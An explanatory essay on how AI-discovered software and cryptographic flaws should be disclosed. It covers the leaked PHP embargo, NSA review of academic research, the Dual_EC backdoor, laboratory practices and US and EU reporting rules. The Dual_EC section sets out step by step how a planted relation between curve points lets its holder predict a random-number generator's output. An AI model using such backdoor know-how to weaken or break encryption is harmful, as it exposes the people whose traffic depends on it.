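That autumn, flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, severely tested the usual way of handling software flaws. The two PHP flaws could let an attacker take over a server without a password. The security company Calif, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported an attack to PHP's maintainers on 11 August, according to ITmedia's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる”*. The maintainers worked on a fix in private and planned to release it on 22 October.

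On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread on forums and social media. One person who posted them, a self-employed consultant, later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. About five hours after the leak, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The next morning Chainguard, a software supplier, released patched versions of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study those versions to work out the flaws while other users still had no patch.

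The maintainers brought their own release forward to 21 October, but attackers had already started trying to exploit the flaws. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that it had recorded an attempted attack on a decoy server on 17 October and did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that night.

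The damage seems to have been small. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack was harder to carry out on real websites than in a demonstration. Website owners could also protect themselves by installing the update, using a firewall that blocked the known malicious requests, or switching the site off, as London's Metropolitan Police and Australia's cyber-security agency did. The update did not reach everyone at once, because nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

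### Why an algorithm is harder to repair

PHP's foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 contractors, but they can write one fix for all PHP users. Nobody can do that for RSA or an elliptic curve. NIST can withdraw a standard, but it can't change the phones, payment terminals and industrial controllers that use it. Many applications and devices contain their own copy of the cryptographic code, so organisations have to update each one separately, as the security company QuSecure pointed out to MeriTalk.

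Two machines also need a shared algorithm to communicate. A browser maker that adds a new one early still has to wait for websites to support it. If the browser keeps the old algorithm for sites that haven't added the new one, an attacker may be able to force both ends to use the old one, which is called a downgrade attack.

A firewall can't stop someone from decrypting recorded traffic, because that person never contacts the victim. Recorded traffic also makes it very hard to choose a date for publication. Suppose an organisation finishes replacing its key-exchange method at the end of 2030, and a file it sent just before then has to stay secret for 15 years. Anyone who recorded the file could read it as soon as they learned how the attack worked, so the attack would have to remain secret until the end of 2045, whereas the PHP embargo failed after about ten weeks.

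Delaying publication helps more when the attack forges signatures, because a forging method is mostly useless once browsers and devices stop accepting the old type of signature. A company with an attack on elliptic curves could therefore have a good reason to wait for that change, even though no realistic delay would protect all the recorded messages.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The US government has tried once before to review cryptographic research ahead of publication. Until the 1970s, the NSA did most of the serious work on ciphers in the United States. University researchers then began publishing their own. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE, an engineers' society, that papers at its next conference might break weapons export rules, which also covered cryptography. The NSA said it had not asked him to write.

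Two students of Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, were due to speak at the conference. Hellman gave their talks himself because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend. At MIT, the inventors of RSA held back copies of their paper for months after offering them to readers of *Scientific American*.

In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The order made it a crime for him to discuss the invention. The university protested, and the government lifted the order within a few months. That May, Justice Department lawyers advised that requiring a licence to publish privately developed cryptographic research would violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

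Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. With the agency's encouragement, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, organised the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. If the agency objected, an author could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three chosen by the president's science adviser from the Council's nominees. Authors could still publish even if the committee sided with the agency. Davida dissented, arguing that restraints on research would harm the country more than publication would.

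Some researchers did send in their papers, and the NSA seldom objected. But the main journals and conferences never required review before publication, and the arrangement mattered less as the field grew and spread abroad. It also failed in one important case when the agency did object. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose talks Hellman had given in 1977. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it and the company agreed, but somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

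IBM and the NSA together kept a secret for longer. In 1974, IBM researchers working on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the predecessor of AES, discovered what is now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes from round to round. IBM designed DES to resist the attack and kept the technique secret at the request of the NSA, which already knew about it.

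Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently discovered and published the same technique, and used it to break several ciphers whose designers had not known about it. IBM confirmed the history in 1994. The episode is probably the closest precedent for an AI company reporting a discovery to the NSA. Keeping the technique secret protected the American standard for about 16 years, while people who relied on other ciphers had no warning.

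### How Dual_EC damaged trust in the agency

The NSA's reputation suffered much more from Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator it had promoted. Programs need random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. NIST included Dual_EC in a standard in 2006.

The generator uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and keeps a secret number, *s*. To produce its output, it adds *Q* to itself *s* times and releases most of one coordinate of the resulting point. To get its next secret number, it adds *P* to itself *s* times and uses a coordinate of the result.

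This is safe if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. But suppose the person who chose the points started with *Q* and made *P* by adding *Q* to itself *d* times. That person can take the point behind an output, *s* × *Q*, and add it to itself *d* times. The result is *s* × *d* × *Q*, which equals *s* × *P* and so reveals the next secret number. The output leaves out only 16 binary digits of the coordinate, so they need to try at most 65,536 possibilities. After that, they can predict everything the generator produces.

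Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone actually had *d*, and NIST left the generator in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption, and they linked Dual_EC to it. NIST told people to stop using the generator and removed it the next year. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's version of *Q*, apparently to read other people's traffic, so whoever controlled the points could exploit the weakness.

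In their history of the affair, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) call it a "serious failure" for NIST, which had gradually won the trust of academic cryptographers. An outside panel reviewed NIST's cryptographic standards afterwards. According to NIST, the panel included Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, and Bart Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium. The panel's members concluded that NIST had to be able to judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it if necessary.

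The NSA used secret knowledge to protect the public in the case of DES, and seems to have used it against the public in the case of Dual_EC. Both times, outsiders had to wait years to find out which it was doing. A company that takes a new attack to the agency today has the same difficulty knowing how the agency will use it.

### What laboratories and cryptographers do now

Before publishing the HAWK attack, Anthropic consulted the scheme's designers and the US government. It also shared its lattice findings with the government, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Telling HAWK's designers made sense because they could withdraw the scheme, which nobody used. The inventors of RSA, by contrast, have no control over the systems that use it.

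Laboratories can also consult CIRG, the panel that assessed the lattice papers. According to its website, the group offers advice on disclosing a break, communicating with the people affected, and planning to replace the algorithm. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that CIRG's members serve independently of their employers. The group can tell a laboratory whether an attack is real and which systems it threatens, but it can't make a laboratory wait or publish, or order a bank to change its software.

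OpenAI has reportedly tried to avoid unplanned discoveries. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and do more damage than the PHP flaws, The Free Press Journal reported. The instruction bars staff from putting such questions to the models or running open-ended research of their own, but it does not end OpenAI's cryptography work. Some second-hand accounts say the company now shares its work on breaking encryption only on a "need to know" basis. OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the message when the story came out on 30 November.

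Chen's instruction could prevent an employee from finding a serious attack before the company has a plan for handling it. But it can't stop anyone else from finding that attack, and OpenAI has released models that outsiders can run on their own computers. The instruction is also hard to reconcile with the advice of two CIRG members. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who wants people to keep trying to break cryptography, wrote that using AI for this "is a must". Chris Peikert asked laboratories to give academic cryptographers their most capable models and enough computing time to test them properly and, like CIRG, to report failed attacks. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, he argued that uncertainty about what the models can do might push people away from sound schemes.

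The classified briefing that Representatives Walkinshaw and Thompson requested in November would also cover what agencies need to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. It would inform lawmakers about a discovery without settling how to disclose it. Bill Wright, who handles government affairs for the data-storage company Everpure, told MeriTalk that the government needs a formal process for evaluating, disclosing and responding to weaknesses found with AI.

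### Executive Order 14412 and the duty to report

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026 to speed up the government's move to post-quantum cryptography. Its deadlines are about five years earlier than the previous ones for many organisations, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). The main dates below come from the order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026); budget director Vought's memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026); and Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*.

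| Date | What has to change |
|---|---|
| From 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| End of 2030 | Civilian agencies' most important systems must use post-quantum key exchange |
| End of 2030 | Contractors covered by a planned rule must meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones |
| End of 2031 | Civilian agencies' most important systems must use post-quantum signatures |
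| 2035 | Remaining civilian systems and all national security systems should have changed |

The order requires officials to propose the rule for contractors within 180 days, by 19 December 2026. All of these dates were set with quantum computers in mind, and the order does not mention AI. If a company already has an attack that works on ordinary computers, most of the deadlines are too late.

Vought's memorandum is more useful if an algorithm is broken unexpectedly, because it requires cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system. For example, Vought tells agencies to name the algorithm in a settings file instead of writing it into the program, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version. Vought is warier of hybrids than CIRG is, calling them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", but lets agencies use them.

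The order does not require an AI company to tell the government about a weakness it has found. The nearest provision concerns contractors' policies for receiving reports of security flaws. It directs officials to propose a rule, due in March 2027, requiring these policies to cover cryptographic flaws. The rule would help people report weak encryption in a contractor's system, but it would not require a laboratory to report an attack on the underlying mathematics.

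State and European laws leave much the same gap. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury. A mathematical discovery on a company's own computers would not normally count. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They might mention code-breaking in these summaries, but the law sets no deadline for reporting a particular attack.

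The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw in their product that attackers are actively exploiting. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Both duties depend on an attack or some other harm, so they apparently wouldn't apply to a laboratory that discovers an unused method of breaking elliptic-curve cryptography.

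### What a government can do with early notice

Unlike a company, a government can order its own agencies to replace an algorithm, bring competing companies together, and ask intelligence staff whether adversaries seem to know about the attack. It may also have mathematicians who can find a mistake in the attack, or a version that needs less computing power. Their findings would help officials decide whether the attack threatens a few embassies or every online shop.

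An official warning can also reach people who ignore other warnings. Jeffrey Hoffstein, a mathematician at Brown University and a pioneer of lattice cryptography, told AFP that he had tried to persuade banks to adopt quantum-resistant encryption and that "all one gets back is a big yawn". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the interview. A bank might react differently to a regulator, but it would still have to test any replacement encryption with its payment processors. If an attack became public before those tests were complete, the bank could have to choose between processing unsafe transactions and stopping them.

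Early notice helps only if officials use it to prepare. The NSA published a warning after the companies came forward in late 2026, which is evidence that it would not always keep a discovery secret. But several companies already knew about the attack, so the agency was unlikely to be able to keep it secret for long, and it might act differently if only one laboratory came to it.

### The case against telling the NSA first

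Because the NSA also breaks codes, it might want to use a new attack before anyone can defend against it. The US government has a procedure for this kind of conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, several agencies, including the NSA and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, decide together whether to disclose a flaw the government knows about or keep it secret for intelligence and police work. Once a year, they review the flaws they have kept secret.

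The charter has weaknesses here. The NSA provides the secretariat that runs the process. Agreements with outside partners can restrict what the government discloses, so a company that reports an attack under a confidentiality agreement may make disclosure harder. The process is also designed mainly for flaws in products, which a vendor can repair.

In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure doesn't show how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them, or how important the others were. One attack on a widely used elliptic curve could be worth more to a spy agency than hundreds of ordinary software flaws. A company could reduce the risk that a single agency keeps a discovery secret by telling NIST, CISA and an allied government at the same time as the NSA.

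Consultation also reaches some organizations and not others. Linux distributors and some vendors received PHP's fixes in advance, while a volunteer-run software repository had no updates ready on release day, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Cloudflare was briefed on the cryptographic discoveries in December, but Mozilla said nobody had told it what they were. Allied governments are in a similar position. On 2 December Germany's BSI told AFP that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption. An agency might say that because it had heard nothing, or because it had promised not to repeat what it had heard.

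But the larger the group, the more likely someone is to leak. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, by the web security company Akamai, notes that the rules for sharing embargoed information are not legally binding and work only because participants choose to follow them. It criticises firms that used early knowledge of the PHP flaws to attract publicity. An attack on a bank's encryption would be much more valuable to a thief or a foreign government than to a marketing department, so voluntary restraint would be even less reliable.

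Secrecy also loses its value when someone else makes the same discovery. OpenAI independently identified the cause of one PHP flaw on the day Calif reported it, and the security company Wiz reported another way of attacking it 13 days later. These examples can't establish how often this happens, because a discovery made only once and kept secret goes unrecorded. But AI companies train their models on much of the same mathematics and apply them to the same famous problems, so it would be rash for one of them to expect a discovery to stay secret for anything like the 16 years that differential cryptanalysis did.

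Some researchers may stop working on dangerous problems, or stop telling officials about them. The 1977 letter made two universities cautious even though it had no legal force. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave companies a newer reason to hesitate. The government restricted the model within days of hearing a private warning about it, so a laboratory that reports an alarming discovery has to consider that officials may restrict the model that made it.

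Reviewers can also miss mistakes that a wider audience would catch. On 31 July Daniel Simon, known for his early work on quantum computing, circulated a draft of an algorithm that, if correct, would have seriously undermined confidence in lattice cryptography. About two weeks later three other researchers proved that his approach could not work, according to Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing certificates. If the draft had been shown only to a government, that government might have started replacing sound algorithms.

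Secrecy is hardest to justify when a result threatens no system in use. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, agreed with Anthropic's other critics that there had been "little reason" to keep the lattice papers secret for so long.

### Time limits on secrecy

None of the arrangements that AI companies and cryptographers are known to have adopted for broken algorithms sets a time limit on secrecy. Anthropic named no maximum period when it asked its question in July. CIRG's stated purpose includes no timetable, and the reports of Chen's instruction give no end date. The request from Congress also has no time limit, since it concerns who should be told about a discovery.

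The older government rules are a little firmer. A secrecy order on a patent application normally lasts a year, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process requires a yearly review of each flaw the government withholds. But officials can renew the order or keep the flaw secret after the review, so neither rule guarantees publication. Only the deadlines for disclosing software flaws have real force. CERT/CC and Anthropic allow more time for flaws in shared standards, but neither has said how much more time there should be for an algorithm used by billions of people.

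Two deadlines would probably work better than one. Users need to know which algorithm and key sizes are affected long before they need to know how the attack works. A company and the agencies it consults could agree to publish those details within days and withhold the method until browsers and certificate authorities had stopped relying on the algorithm. Naming the algorithm would give other laboratories a clue, as the NSA's hints did in December, so the second deadline would need a firm limit in case someone rebuilt the attack sooner. Any extension would be easier to trust if it required the agreement of someone outside the intelligence agencies.
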